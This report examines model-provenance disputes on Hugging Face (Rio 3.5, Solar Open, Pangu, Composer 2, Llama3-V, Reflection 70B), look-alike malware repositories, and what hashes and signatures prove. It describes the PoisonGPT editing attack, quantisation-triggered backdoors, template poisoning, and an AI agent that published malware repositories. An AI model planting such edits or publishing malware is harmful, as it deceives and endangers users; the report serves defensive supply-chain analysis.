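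The lab slightly overstated its finding when it called the recipe "exact" in a post on X. All the estimates of α are below 0.6, and they differ a little between parts of the model, whereas a merge with a single ratio should give the same value everywhere. The fits also leave a remainder of 12% to 18% of the distance from Qwen to Rio. Rounding may explain much of this, since the usual sixteen-bit format keeps only two or three significant digits and fine-tuning tends to change weights by a few per cent. These figures alone don't rule out a small amount of extra training.

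Nex-AGI's second piece of evidence was an identity test. Rio's online service used a system prompt that identified the model as Rio. Nex-AGI asked the model 120 questions about its identity without that prompt, and 95 of the answers (79.2%) contained the name "Nex", while none contained "Rio". Some answers repeated Nex-AGI's description of itself word for word.

Models often misidentify themselves, but usually as ChatGPT or another famous system. Nex was new and little known, so a model was unlikely to have picked up the name from the web. The test was still weaker evidence than the weights, because a model IplanRio had trained on Nex's answers might have replied the same way.

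The published test scores fit the accusation too. This table combines the scores on Rio's original card with those from Nex-AGI's *Nex-N2-Pro* card and a later post by the lab:

| Test | Qwen3.5-397B | Rio 3.5 | Nex-N2-Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 | 52.5 | 70.8 | 75.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro | 50.9 | 58.1 | 58.8 |
| SWE-Bench Verified | 76.2 | 80.2 | 80.8 |
| Apex | 9.4 | 29.2 | 36.5 |
| IFEval | 92.6 | 93.4 | 94.0 |
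| GPQA Diamond | 88.4 | 90.9 | 90.7 |

Rio scores between Nex and Qwen on every test except the last, where it beats Nex by 0.2 points. This is only weak evidence that Rio is a merge of the two, because a merged model can score outside that range and the developers ran their own tests. But the scores suggest that most of the "Gains Over Base Model" listed on IplanRio's card came from Nex-AGI's work. AkitaOnRails had separately tested both models on one programming task, where Nex-N2-Pro scored 83 out of 100 and Qwen scored 42.

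IplanRio soon admitted the merge. According to AkitaOnRails, the correction came about an hour after the accusation. In the new card, Prefeitura do Rio's *Rio-3.5-Open-397B*, IplanRio names both source models, apologises, and says it uploaded "the base merged version" by mistake. It says the intended release had also gone through on-policy distillation, in which a student model writes its own answers and learns from a stronger model's assessment of them. The card does not name the stronger model.

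*Prefeitura do Rio é acusada de cópia ao lançar modelo de IA* (Gonçalves, 2026) reports that IplanRio gave much the same account to the Brazilian technology site TecMundo. IplanRio blamed the missing credit on human error and defended merging as a cheap and responsible use of open models. Both of the merged models have the Apache 2.0 licence, which allows merging but requires redistributors to keep certain notices.

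IplanRio removed many of the weight files and promised to upload the right model as soon as possible. No corrected version seems to have appeared, so nobody outside IplanRio has been able to check for the distillation. On 20 June the repository page showed 190,694 downloads in the past month, so the merge may have spread widely before the correction.

Copies of Rio remained on the hub. The card on Manusagents' copy still credited only Qwen and gave the licence as MIT. In July, another redistributor, tarruda, offered a quantised version, *Rio-3.5-Open-397B-GGUF*, with a card that credits Nex-AGI and explains the dispute. tarruda also replaced Rio's chat template because it contained misleading information about the model's training. However, the model tree on that page lists only Qwen as the parent, so anyone relying on it would still miss Nex.

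The admission established what went into the published model, but not in what proportions. The only figures for the proportions come from Nex-AGI, which had an interest in the result. AkitaOnRails did not repeat Nex-AGI's calculation, and tarruda had not verified it. Neither the distilled model's existence nor a deliberate omission has been proved. The mistaken upload could explain the missing training, but not the missing credit. By its own account, IplanRio planned to use Nex-N2-Pro all along, so it should have credited that model on the card for either version.

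Nex-AGI has faced a similar complaint about a smaller model, *Nex-N2-mini*. In a discussion on the model's page, a user called the card deceptive because the model tree did not show the model as a fine-tune of Qwen and the card mentioned Qwen only once, two-thirds of the way down. The lab replied that it had never meant to hide this. Another user pointed out that the mention was next to the test results, where most readers look first. The complaint is less serious than the one against IplanRio because Nex-AGI did name the parent model, but a tool that reads only lineage fields would have missed the parent in both cases.

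### Solar Open 100B

The Korean company Upstage developed Solar Open 100B for a government programme to build AI models in South Korea from scratch. On 1 January 2026, Ko Suk-hyun, the head of the Korean company Sionic AI, alleged that Upstage had derived the model from GLM-4.5-Air, a model by the Chinese company Zhipu AI. If this was true, Upstage could have lost its place in the programme.

The main evidence was a reported cosine similarity of 96.8% between the two models' LayerNorm weights. LayerNorm is a normalisation layer that multiplies each dimension of the signal by its own weight. These weights usually start at 1 and seldom become negative during training.

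That alone is enough to make unrelated models look alike. Take two independent lists of d weights, a and b, each with mean 1 and standard deviation 0.2. The average product of two entries is 1 × 1 = 1, so Σaᵢbᵢ is about d. The average squared entry is 1² + 0.2² = 1.04, so Σaᵢ² and Σbᵢ² are each about 1.04d. The cosine is therefore about

d / √(1.04d × 1.04d) = 1/1.04 ≈ 0.96.

The two lists have nothing in common except that both are mostly positive. Randomly shuffling one of them would leave the cosine at about 0.96, even though each weight would then be paired with the wrong one. The cosine here depends only on the standard deviation as a fraction of the mean. A fraction of 0.18 gives the 96.8% in the accusation, and 0.10 gives 99%.

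Subtracting each list's mean before computing the cosine fixes this problem and gives the Pearson correlation. For independent lists, this correlation is close to 0. Each LayerNorm in these models has 4,096 weights, so the correlation's standard deviation is about 0.016.

Upstage denied the charge, and its chief executive, Kim Sung-hoon, held a public session in Seoul on 2 January to answer it. Kim showed training logs and intermediate checkpoints.

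Training records can show whether a model was trained from scratch or from another model's finished weights. A model with random weights does no better than guessing among all the tokens in its vocabulary. With 200,000 tokens, its average loss (the negative log of the probability it gives to the right token) starts at about ln 200,000, or 12.2. A model that starts from finished weights has a far lower initial loss. Someone could forge a graph of the loss, but a full series of checkpoints is much harder to fake, because each has to work as a model and follow plausibly from the one before.

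Ko apologised the next day for publishing the claim without checking it thoroughly enough. Sionic AI then published a new study of the same weights, *Solar-GLM Derivation Analysis Revisited*, which gives the original similarity as 0.99 instead of 96.8%. It adds two comparisons that the accusation should have included, one with INTELLECT-3, a known fine-tune of GLM-4.5-Air, and one with Phi-3.5-MoE, which Microsoft developed independently.

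| Pair | Cosine | Correlation after subtracting the means |
|---|---|---|
| Solar and GLM | 0.95 | 0.01 |
| GLM and INTELLECT-3 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Phi and Solar | 0.99 | 0.02 |
| Phi and GLM | 0.99 | 0.02 |

The Phi figures are for the most similar layer in each pair. In their most similar layer, Solar and GLM have a cosine of 0.99 and a correlation of 0.02, so they look no more closely related to each other than either does to Phi.

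Sionic AI also considered whether INTELLECT-3 matched GLM only because its developer had frozen the LayerNorm weights during fine-tuning. The weights had not been frozen. More than 90% of the values had changed in each of the first three layers, and fewer than 10% in layers from the fourteenth on. The models still matched because the changes were very small.

Another possibility was that Upstage had copied GLM's layers but moved them to different positions, so the study compared every layer of Solar with every layer of GLM. The average correlation was 0.0130 for layers in the same position and 0.0108 for the rest, with no pattern of matches between shifted layers. Both averages are slightly above zero, but they are nearly the same, so the excess is not evidence of copying.

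Sionic AI concludes that LayerNorm weights, which make up less than 0.0002% of the model, are not enough to decide the question. A copier could also hide a match by reordering the dimensions, which would bring the correlation down to about 0. Reordering alone can't explain this case, because it leaves the values unchanged, and in the layer that the study plots, Solar's values mostly lie between 0.2 and 0.8 and GLM's between 0.5 and 1.0. A copier could also rescale the values, but nobody has produced evidence of that, and it would not explain the training records.

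The study recommends further tests with HuRef and REEF. HuRef would be a reasonable choice, but REEF might well have repeated the mistake, because it readily classifies unrelated models as related.

Strong evidence indicates that Upstage did not copy GLM's weights. It does not show whether Upstage's training data included text written by GLM or any other model, but Ko did not allege that.

### Pangu Pro MoE

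Huawei released the weights of Pangu Pro MoE at the end of June 2025. It is a mixture-of-experts model with 72 billion parameters, of which about 16 billion are active for each token, and Huawei said it had trained the model on its own Ascend chips. Within days, a group using the name HonestAGI alleged on GitHub that Huawei had made the model by upcycling Qwen-2.5 14B (building a larger model from copied parts of a smaller one) and then training it further.

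HonestAGI's fingerprint uses the spread of the weights in each layer. For a matrix with n entries w₁ to wₙ and mean w̄, the standard deviation is

σ = √(Σ(wᵢ − w̄)² / n).

Doing this for one type of attention matrix in every layer gives a profile, a list with one number per layer. The method rescales the profiles of two models and computes their correlation. The idea is that long further training changes individual weights a lot but leaves the profile mostly intact. The profile also doesn't depend on the order of the neurons. For Pangu Pro MoE and Qwen-2.5 14B, the correlation was 0.927, which HonestAGI considered far too high for independent models.

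The trouble is again that unrelated models may have something in common. Attention weights often become more or less spread out with depth in a similar way, because developers use similar designs and training methods. Suppose each model's profile is the sum of a shared trend and an independent part of its own. If the trend has variance T and each independent part has variance V, the expected correlation is

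T / (T + V).

A trend that accounts for 92.7% of the variance would produce the reported figure without any copying. Subtracting the mean, which solved the problem for Solar, has no effect on a trend. An investigator would first have to estimate the typical profile from many unrelated models, subtract it, and check whether the remainder still matches.

Defenders of Pangu made this objection in a reply on GitHub. They applied the method to other pairs of models and reported correlations of 0.84 to 0.87, including 0.86 for Baichuan2-13B and Qwen-2.5 14B, which come from different companies. Compared with these values, 0.927 is high but not extraordinary. HonestAGI had also pointed to similar bias terms in the attention layers, but these could come from a shared design choice. It also cited Qwen copyright notices in Pangu's code, which show that Huawei reused code but are weak evidence that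 it reused the weights.

Huawei's Noah's Ark Lab, which develops Pangu, denied the charge on 5 July. It said it had not built the model by further training another company's model and had followed the licences of the open-source code it used. Soon afterwards, an anonymous author who claimed to work on Pangu published a long letter alleging that colleagues had relabelled other companies' models, including Qwen. The letter was detailed, but outsiders could not verify who wrote it, and much of it concerned other Pangu models.

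Later methods do not seem to have settled the matter, but they give a better idea of how far the original evidence can be trusted. The method of Chen and colleagues, which uses nearly the same information, did clearly worse than AWM and Spanner in Ritch's comparison. A profile of this kind is therefore useful for choosing which models to examine, but a single high correlation is not enough for an accusation.

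Better tests exist, and the weights are public. AWM can detect upcycled models that share a tokenizer with the original model, and the second test by Zhu and colleagues can match neurons between models of different designs. If several independent teams found that Pangu's neurons matched Qwen's, Huawei's denial would be hard to maintain. Finding no match would make simple upcycling unlikely, though very long further training might have erased the traces. Huawei could do more to settle the question by letting outsiders examine early checkpoints, which would show directly what training started from.

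### Composer 2 and Llama3-V

Two other disputes ended with the developers' admissions. In March 2026, the company behind the programming tool Cursor launched Composer 2 as its own coding model without mentioning a base model in the announcement. A user soon noticed an internal model name containing "kimi-k2p5-rl" in the tool's network traffic. The name suggested that Composer 2 was built by applying reinforcement learning to Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model by the Chinese company Moonshot AI.

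Cursor confirmed that Composer 2 was built on Moonshot's Kimi. A senior employee, Lee Robinson, said that only about a quarter of the computing power behind the final model had gone into the base, and a co-founder, Aman Sanger, said it was a mistake not to have mentioned the base. Moonshot said that Cursor had used Kimi through an authorised commercial arrangement with a hosting company. Composer 2's weights are not public, so outsiders can't check how much Cursor's training changed them. Without the leaked name, they would have had only behavioural tests to identify the base.

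In May 2024, three developers, two of them Stanford students, released Llama3-V, a model that answers questions about images. They said they had trained it for under $500. Users then noticed that it closely matched MiniCPM-Llama3-V 2.5, a model from Tsinghua University and the company ModelBest. The two models' configuration and code were nearly the same apart from renamed variables.

The MiniCPM team had an unusually good behavioural test. It had trained its model to read ancient Chinese characters on bamboo strips, using images it had collected and labelled but never published. Llama3-V could also read these characters, and it made similar mistakes. This similarity is much stronger evidence than shared answers to common questions, because the developers of Llama3-V could not have obtained the training data from the web.

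The developers at first denied copying, saying that they had used only MiniCPM's tokenizer. In early June, the two Stanford students apologised and said that the third developer had written the code. The team withdrew the model. The public record does not show who knew about the copying or when.

### What settled each dispute

The disputes over Rio, Composer 2 and Llama3-V each ended with an admission, but only after somebody had found evidence that was hard to explain away. Admissions also usually cover only what the evidence has exposed. IplanRio confirmed the merge but also claimed a training stage that nobody can inspect, and Cursor is the only source for the figure it gave for its own share of the computing power.

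Anyone with the three sets of weights and the formula for α can repeat the Rio calculation without relying on anyone's honesty. But this kind of evidence can disappear when the accused party removes its files. Redistributors' copies may preserve it, though heavy quantisation adds noise to the fit, and an outsider would also have to show that the copy matched the original upload.

A reproducible calculation can still be misleading, as the high LayerNorm similarity between Solar and GLM was. The mistake became clear only when people ran the same calculation on models known to be unrelated. Nex-AGI's analysis was better in this respect because it removed what all Qwen fine-tunes share and checked other fine-tunes as well.

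Training records are the best defence for a developer wrongly accused of copying. A low similarity score may only mean that the copying was well hidden, whereas early checkpoints show which weights training started from. But only the developer can save these checkpoints, and a small team may not. A hub that expects accusations could reasonably advise developers to keep a few early checkpoints and the training log, which costs little compared with training.

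These cases can't show how often uploaders misattribute models. Each involved a prominent model and an accuser with the skill and motive to investigate, and journalists are more likely to report a dispute when a government or a large company is involved. A little-known user who renames somebody else's fine-tune will probably never attract this attention. Misattributions that are successfully concealed go uncounted, and a false accusation, like the one against Upstage, can be reported as widely as a true one. To estimate the frequency, researchers would have to draw repositories at random, including ones with no declared parent, and compare their weights with a large catalogue of possible sources.

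## Impersonation, inflated scores and false popularity

Comparing weights can show what an uploader made a model from, but not whether the account belongs to the organisation its name suggests, whether the scores on the model card came from those weights, or whether many people use the model. Some misleading repositories contain the weights they claim to contain, while others contain no model.

### Look-alike repositories

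In April 2026, OpenAI released Privacy Filter, a model that finds and removes personal information in text (The Hacker News, 2026). On 7 May, the security company HiddenLayer found a fake version at the top of Hugging Face's trending list. HiddenLayer's *Malware Found in Trending Hugging Face Repository "Open-OSS/privacy-filter"* (2026) describes a model card copied almost word for word from OpenAI's, including the link to OpenAI's documentation. The main difference was an instruction to run a script from the repository, and that script installed software that steals passwords.

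The repository had about 244,000 downloads and 667 likes in under 18 hours. Of the accounts that liked it, 504 had names consisting of a first name, a last name and digits, 153 had an adjective, a noun and digits, and ten fitted neither pattern. HiddenLayer concludes that the numbers were almost certainly inflated. That seems right, although some real people choose such names and the company does not compare these accounts with those that liked an ordinary repository. Nobody outside the hub can tell how many of the downloads came from people who were fooled.

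Some of the same accounts followed another account, anthfu, which had uploaded six repositories with a nearly identical script two weeks earlier. One repository was named DeepSeek-V4-Pro, and another was presented as a Qwen model distilled from Anthropic's Claude. Hugging Face removed the fake Privacy Filter after HiddenLayer reported it.

The fake's model card mostly described the real Privacy Filter, so even a careful reader would have learned little about the fake from it. The account name was a better clue, since OpenAI publishes under its own account. A link from OpenAI's announcement would have led users to the right repository, but those who started from the trending list would have seen the fake first.

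The Qwen2 impersonations of autumn 2026 were cruder. The Russian news report *Хотели запустить Qwen2, а запустили криптоферму* (Antipov, 2026) summarises an investigation by Pluto Security, which found 31 malicious repositories under seven accounts, posing as small test versions of Qwen2. They targeted people who run models on servers with graphics cards. The most popular repository, MENXIANGYU/qwen2-tiny, had 28,412 downloads by 28 October. Instead of a model, it contained a script that used the victim's server to mine cryptocurrency.

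Hugging Face's outside scanners, from Protect AI and JFrog, did not flag that repository. They looked for known malware and dangerous file formats, and missed the harmful behaviour because the code was ordinary Python. The code could run only if the user had switched on a setting that lets a repository's own code run when the model loads. Checking the file list would have helped, because the repository had no weights file, which even a tiny model needs.

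After complaints, Hugging Face and the Chinese hub ModelScope removed the first wave of accounts, but 19 more repositories appeared within days. When Antipov wrote, a copy of the main repository was still available under another name.

AI agents can now make these fakes. ThreatRoundup's *An AI Agent Built Hugging Face Malware, Then Leaked Its Own Keys* (2026) describes a case JFrog found on 24 November, in which an AI agent published a fake "llama-3.2-1b-tuned". Five hours later the same account, under a new name, uploaded another repository without weights, and the hub showed no warning. Hugging Face disabled all 13 of the account's repositories that day, and JFrog found no sign of real victims.

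Malicious repositories still seem to be a very small part of the hub. Düzgün (2026), in *GGUF LLM Models with Hidden Malware on Hugging Face Reached 2400+ Victims*, scanned all 3,273,389 public model repositories and found five malicious GGUF models with 2,428 downloads between them. The title counts every download as a victim, which probably overstates the number of victims. But five understates the number of malicious uploads, since the scan concerned one file format and could not include repositories that Hugging Face had already removed. The more relevant risk for a user is coming across a fake, and a fake at the top of the trending list is far easier to come across than most of the other three million repositories.

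### Altered weights under a look-alike name

An impersonator can also upload a working model with a small change. In 2023, Huynh and Hardouin of the security company Mithril Security demonstrated this in *PoisonGPT* with GPT-J-6B, a model from the research group EleutherAI. They altered one fact, so that the model named Yuri Gagarin as the first man on the moon, and uploaded the result under the account name EleuterAI, without the "h".

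They used a published editing method called ROME (Rank-One Model Editing), which changes a single weight matrix W to

W′ = W + uvᵀ,

where u is a column of numbers and vᵀ a row. The method chooses them so that the matrix gives a different output for the chosen subject and nearly the same output for everything else. In GPT-J, such a matrix holds about 67 million of the 6 billion weights, so roughly 99% of the weights stay exactly as they were.

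Any of the weight fingerprints described earlier would correctly match this model to GPT-J, which would reassure a user who asked only about its ancestry. Subtracting GPT-J's weights from the model's would reveal the edit, because the difference would be zero everywhere except in one matrix.

Huynh and Hardouin also ran both models on ToxiGen, a public test, and found a difference of only 0.1% in accuracy. They take this as evidence that benchmarks can't detect such edits. ToxiGen is a poor choice, since it tests whether a model recognises hateful statements and has nothing to do with the moon landing. The conclusion is still probably right, because getting one altered fact wrong lowers the score on a test of 3,000 facts by 0.03 percentage points, and only if the test includes that fact.

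Mithril Security was developing a product to certify where models came from, so it had a commercial reason to make the threat look serious. Hugging Face disabled the repository after the company admitted what it contained. The demonstration shows that the attack was possible, but not that anyone had used it to deceive the public.

### Scores that did not hold up

On 5 September 2024, Matt Shumer, the head of a small AI company, announced Reflection 70B as "the world's top open-source model". He said it was a fine-tuned version of Meta's Llama 3.1 70B, trained on synthetic data from Glaive, a start-up in which he had invested. According to Air Street Press's *Reflections on Reflection*, the testing firm Artificial Analysis reported two days later that the model seemed to do worse than the Llama model it was based on.

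Some researchers had immediately doubted the scores. The 99.2% on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, was especially odd because more than 1% of the test's official answers are thought to be wrong, so a model that solved every problem correctly should score below 99%.

Glaive's founder, Sahil Chaudhary, published an explanation and new scores about a month later. VentureBeat's *Reflection 70B saga continues as training data provider releases post-mortem report* (2024) gives both sets:

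| Test | Announced | Corrected | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU (general knowledge) | 89.9% | 90.94% | +1.0 |
| GPQA (graduate-level science) | 55.3% | 55.6% | +0.3 |
| HumanEval (programming) | 91% | 89.02% | −2.0 |
| MATH (competition mathematics) | 79.7% | 70.8% | −8.9 |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 99.2% | 95.22% | −4.0 |
| IFEval (following instructions) | 90.13% | 87.63% | −2.5 |

These changes differ in importance. HumanEval has 164 problems, so a two-point fall means three more failures. GSM8K has 1,319, and the corrected score means about 52 more. Chaudhary blamed the inflated scores on some tests, including MATH and GSM8K, on a bug in how the evaluation code handled replies from an outside API. The Decoder's *World's best open-source model falls short of promised performance* (2024) quotes Shumer's admission that the model "didn't achieve the benchmarks originally reported".

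Users also suspected that the model Shumer offered through an API was Claude, because some of its answers referred to Claude. Chaudhary could reproduce some of this behaviour but denied using Claude's API or filtering the name "Claude" out of the answers. One user pointed out that a month was long enough to train a new model that behaved the same way. Another found the phrase "as an AI language model" many times in the released training data, which suggests that some of the data came from ChatGPT. A model trained on such text may well misidentify itself, as explained in the earlier section on behaviour.

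RDson (2024) complained in *Legal issue(s)*, posted on the model's page, that the advertised scores did not come from the uploaded weights. Another user replied that they could not reproduce the alleged misconduct. Chaudhary released the weights, data and evaluation code, which let others check the corrected scores but could not prove which model had produced the original ones. VentureBeat reports that the doubts continued. The public evidence supports a finding of at least carelessness, but does not settle whether there was fraud.

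In April 2025, Meta released Llama 4 Maverick and advertised a score of 1417 on LMArena, a site where people vote between two anonymous models' answers. That score put Maverick in second place, but it came from an "experimental" version tuned for conversation, which Meta did not release. The downloadable version came 32nd when LMArena tested it. The score was real, and Meta's announcement had mentioned the experimental version, but the two versions had different weights and nearly the same name.

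Choosing the highest-scoring of several versions can also inflate a score by chance. Researchers later reported that Meta had privately tested 27 versions on LMArena before the release. If 27 versions were equally good and each score had a random error with a standard deviation of 10 points, the highest score would be about 20 points too high on average. That is too little to explain a fall of thirty places, so most of Maverick's fall must reflect a real difference in how much voters liked the two versions.

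In January 2026, IQuest-Coder-V1's developers lowered the open-weight programming model's reported score on SWE-bench Verified from 81.4% to 76.2% after outsiders found a fault in the test set-up. The benchmark consists of 500 real software bugs for a model to fix, so the difference was 26 bugs. The original set-up had let the model read each project's later history, including the official fixes, and the score fell when that history was removed. The outsiders found the fault because they could read records of what the model had done. They could not have found it from a percentage on a model card alone.

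### Names borrowed from closed models

Many uploaders now advertise small models as distilled from famous closed ones. Providers of closed models don't usually release full token probabilities, so "distilled" here generally means fine-tuned on text generated by the closed model. Comparing weights can confirm the open-weight parent, often a Qwen model, but provides no evidence about the supposed teacher.

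In July 2026, a user uploaded a model called fable-traces to Hugging Face. The name suggests that it was trained on recorded outputs ("traces") of Claude Fable, one of Anthropic's closed models. According to its model card, it is a compact model built on Qwen3-4B and "tuned for short, conversational replies". Someone complained on the model's page that it answered every question, including a request for a simple program, by saying that Egypt had beaten Australia at the World Cup.

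The card now ends with a disclaimer that the model is a joke. The disclaimer was apparently added later, because in another discussion on the page one user called for one before a reply quoted it. The page showed 5,345 downloads in a month. The first user to complain suggested that people might have found the model by typing "fable" into the search bar of a program for running models at home.

Other people then treated the joke as a normal release. One account published a converted copy, and another published a version it had edited to stop the model refusing requests. Both kept the disclaimer, but Featherless's *AliesTaha/fable-traces* (2026), a hosting company's catalogue page, omits it. The page recommends the model as "ideal for chat-based interactions", apparently by rephrasing the original card, although a brief test of the model would have revealed the problem.

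Serious releases of this kind can be much better documented. The *Qwable-v1* card on Hugging Face describes the model as distilled from Claude Fable 5 and names its parent model and its training set of 4,659 examples, or about 12.2 million tokens. DeepSeek used about 800,000 examples to make its distilled versions of R1. A few thousand examples can change a model's style and habits, but are unlikely to transfer most of a much larger model's ability. The parent was also advertised as distilled from an earlier Claude model, so a user has two distillation claims to check.

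The *Parable Qwen3 4B fable* card also names the model's training sets and their licences. It warns that the companies whose models produced the text may restrict its use, and that the model's focus on programming reduced its general knowledge.

A buyer who wanted to test a claim of distillation would need several things:

- The exact name and version of the teacher, with the prompts, the answers and the dates on which the uploader collected them. These still don't prove who wrote the answers, since anyone can label text as Claude's. Anthropic could check its logs, but has little reason to do so for a stranger.
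- The parent's weights and the training script. With these, the buyer can confirm that training took place and, if the model is small enough, repeat it and compare the results.
- Scores for the model and its parent on the same new tasks, under the same settings. If both models are right about half the time, reliably detecting a five-point improvement takes roughly 1,600 questions for each, or fewer if the analysis compares the models question by question.
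- Answers from the teacher and from some unrelated models, to see whether the student resembles the teacher more than chance would explain. As the section on behaviour found, there is little evidence yet that such tests can identify a teacher.

For most buyers, the comparison with the parent is the most useful, because they probably want to know whether the model is better than the free Qwen model it came from. If it isn't, it hardly matters whether the training text was really Claude's.

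An automated agent that picks models for a task would need the same information in a form it can read. The hub's lineage and dataset entries provide part of it. But the hub doesn't infer distillation links, so an agent is likely to find the teacher only in the name or the text of the card. It should treat both as unverified. Before installing anything, it could also run a short test in a closed environment with the repository's own code switched off. Ten unrelated questions would have ruled out fable-traces, and a check for weight files would have ruled out qwen2-tiny.

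### Downloads, likes and trending position

The public download count on Hugging Face measures traffic, mainly requests for certain files, often the small config.json. A script can make these requests without downloading the weights or running the model. Legitimate software also makes them repeatedly, for example when a company's test system reloads a model every night.

Each account can like a model only once, but accounts are easy to create. The fake Privacy Filter had only 667 likes, so a few hundred fake accounts and many automated downloads were apparently enough for first place. A model's trending position adds little independent evidence because it reflects recent activity of the same kind. It also attracts real users, whose downloads make the inflated count more convincing.

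A long record is somewhat harder to fake, since a malicious repository has to stay online until somebody examines it. But a few weeks are not enough. Pluto Security dates the start of the Qwen2 campaign to September, and the campaign's main repository was still collecting downloads in October. A history of use by people the user can identify, such as bug reports from known developers or a link from the original developer's site, is better evidence.

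Popularity can still be useful. A widely used quantised model is more likely to work with common software, and its users are more likely to have found obvious defects. But popularity offers little protection against a change like the one in PoisonGPT, which a user would notice only by asking about the altered subject.

### Leaderboards and recorded results

When a leaderboard runs its own tests, uploaders can't simply report a false score. Hugging Face did this for about two years with its Open LLM Leaderboard, which it closed in March 2025. But the test questions were public, so a developer could train on them, deliberately or by accident, and rise in the ranking without making a better model.

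High rank is also a poor sign of careful documentation. Chakraborti and colleagues (2024) studied 7,902 Hugging Face projects and found that those that reported evaluations were much more likely to also document risks. But among 789 entries on the hub's most popular leaderboard, the top performers documented risks less, possibly because people who compete for rank spend their time on what the leaderboard measures. The study covers only what developers wrote, so it doesn't show that the leading models were more dangerous, but a user who picks the top entry may get less information about its limits.

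Since early 2026, Hugging Face has had a standard format for recording benchmark scores. Each result is stored in a file in the model's repository, with the benchmark's name, the score and, optionally, the date and a link to the source. The hub shows these results on the model's page and collects them in a leaderboard on the benchmark's page. Anyone can propose a result for someone else's model, and the hub labels it as coming from the community until the owner accepts it. A result can get a "verified" badge if the test ran on Hugging Face's computers with a standard testing program.

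This would have helped with Reflection 70B, because independent testers could have put their lower scores next to Shumer's on the same page. The file's history also shows who changed a score and when. But a repository's owner can hide a proposed result by closing it, which is a considerable weakness when the dispute is with the owner. An unverified entry is still only a claim, and a tidy format may make it look better supported than it is.

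A verified score can show that a model got a particular result on a test, but not that the developer kept the questions out of the training data. It also applies only to the version tested, so a redistributor who quantises a model and copies the original scores onto the new card is reporting results for different weights. The redistributor would have to rerun the tests to know whether the scores still hold.

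## What hashes and signatures can prove

Test scores, warnings and fingerprint results apply to particular files. A user can check whether a download is one of those files by comparing their hashes, short codes that in practice change if any byte of the file changes.

### The same file or a different one

The usual hash function, SHA-256, turns a file of any size into 256 bits. That allows about 10⁷⁷ results, so two different files practically never share one. Hugging Face displays the hash of each large file in a repository. Hashes are quick to compute. At a gigabyte per second, hashing the 80 gigabytes of flint's full weights would take 80 seconds.

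Liu and Tsai (2026), in *What You Sign Is Not What You Run*, followed one model, Alibaba's Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, through conversion and quantisation. If someone had uploaded Alibaba's weights file unchanged under a new name, its hash would have stayed the same, and anyone could have proved the copying by comparing the two files' hashes.

A redistributor called bartowski converted a model's weights to a 16-bit GGUF file, quantised that to about four bits per weight and uploaded both files. Each step produced a new hash, although the model had barely changed. A hash mismatch therefore shows only that two files differ, and one could be a converted copy of the other, a fine-tune of it or an unrelated model.

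A user could try repeating the redistributor's steps and comparing the results. Liu and Tsai reproduced bartowski's 16-bit file exactly by running the same converter on Alibaba's files. They then quantised that file on two kinds of computer, with two settings on each. The four attempts gave three different results, none of which matched bartowski's quantised file.

### Why honest copies differ

The difference comes from rounding. Quantisation divides the weights into blocks and stores each weight as a small whole number, with one scale per block by which those numbers are multiplied. To find the best scale, the software does many calculations of the form a × b + c. Some processors round only at the end, and others also round after the multiplication. With three significant digits, 1.01 × 1.01 − 1.02 is 0.0001 if the processor rounds once and 0 if it rounds twice. Such differences occasionally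 lead the software to choose a different scale, which changes the stored numbers.

The two rounding methods produced versions of the 1.5-billion-parameter model with nearly the same quality. On a standard text, their perplexities (a measure of how badly a model predicts text) were 10.750 and 10.744, a difference that could be chance.

In August 2026, Liu and Tsai examined the 200 most downloaded GGUF repositories on Hugging Face, 198 of which had a model file. None recorded everything an outsider would need to repeat the quantisation and interpret a mismatch. The original weights and calibration data were available for up to 148 of them. Nineteen model cards named the version of llama.cpp, the usual quantisation program. None gave the compiler, processor type or rounding setting, partly because GGUF has no standard field for them.

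The missing details are small. One is the rounding setting. Another is the recipe, meaning the precision chosen for each tensor. The label "Q4_K_M" names a standard recipe, but bartowski had departed from it for some models. The actual recipe is in the header of the published file, where a checker can read it. This table shows how many tensors matched the published Q4_K_M file:

| Model | Tensors | ARM computer, card's information only | ARM, with the recipe | Intel-type computer, with the recipe |
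|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-0.8B | 335 | 140 | 193 | 335 |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 441 | 184 | 252 | 441 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 339 | 141 | 141 | 170 |

The Qwen3.5 models also matched completely on the ARM computer once the researchers changed its rounding setting. The 7-billion-parameter model used an older version of llama.cpp that adapts to the machine that compiles it, and the researchers never found bartowski's set-up.

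The publisher also has to supply the calibration file, which records how much each weight matters on sample text. When Liu and Tsai recomputed one from the same text, its values typically differed by about 0.006%, enough to change 141 of the 335 tensors in the quantised model.

If an exact match is impossible, a checker could test whether the differences are larger than rounding would cause, but this test is much weaker. In these experiments, random tampering with up to about 0.2% of the weights (3 million in a model of this size) could pass as rounding, and a targeted edit escaped the test altogether. Checking a sample of tensors is not much better. Even if the checker compared about 320 of the 339 tensors, someone who altered one tensor would have a 5% chance of escaping detection.

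If repeating the quantisation produces an exact match, that proves the redistributor quantised the model honestly, but not that the original was safe. Researchers have shown that a developer can prepare weights that behave normally until somebody quantises them. Repeating the quantisation would then reproduce the bad behaviour.

### What a signature adds

A hash doesn't show who published a file, so a publisher can also sign the file using a pair of keys, one private and one public. The publisher computes a signature from the private key and the file's hash, and anyone with the public key can check that the signature matches the hash. Producing a valid signature without the private key is practically impossible, so a valid signature shows that someone who held that key signed exactly these bytes.

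A valid signature doesn't show that the publisher's claims are true. If IplanRio had signed its first upload of Rio 3.5, the signature would have been valid and the model card would still have omitted Nex-N2-Pro. The account behind the fake Privacy Filter could also have signed its malicious script. A signature is still useful in a dispute because the publisher can't as easily deny having released the file, unless somebody stole the key.

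Redistribution also breaks the link to the original developer. A signature from Alibaba would cover only Alibaba's files, not bartowski's quantised version. A signature from bartowski would show that the quantised file came from bartowski, but as Liu and Tsai point out, a redistributor who had added a backdoor could produce an equally valid signature.

### Signing a model, step by step

The main standard comes from the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), an industry group. Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues (2025), in *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification*, explain how it works:

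1. The publisher's program computes a hash of every file in the model's folder, including the configuration and tokenizer.
2. It lists the files and their hashes in a manifest.
3. It signs the manifest, so that changing any listed file makes the check fail.
4. It saves the manifest and signature as a separate file and leaves the model itself unchanged.
5. The user's program recomputes the hashes, compares them with the manifest, and checks the signature against the publisher the user expects.

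Publishers should sign every file in a model release, not just the weights. *Conjunctive Poisoning in AI Supply-Chain Applications* (2026) describes an attack that alters templates and leaves the signed weights unchanged. According to the paper, signing and checking the complete release prevents this, but publishers on open hubs rarely do so.

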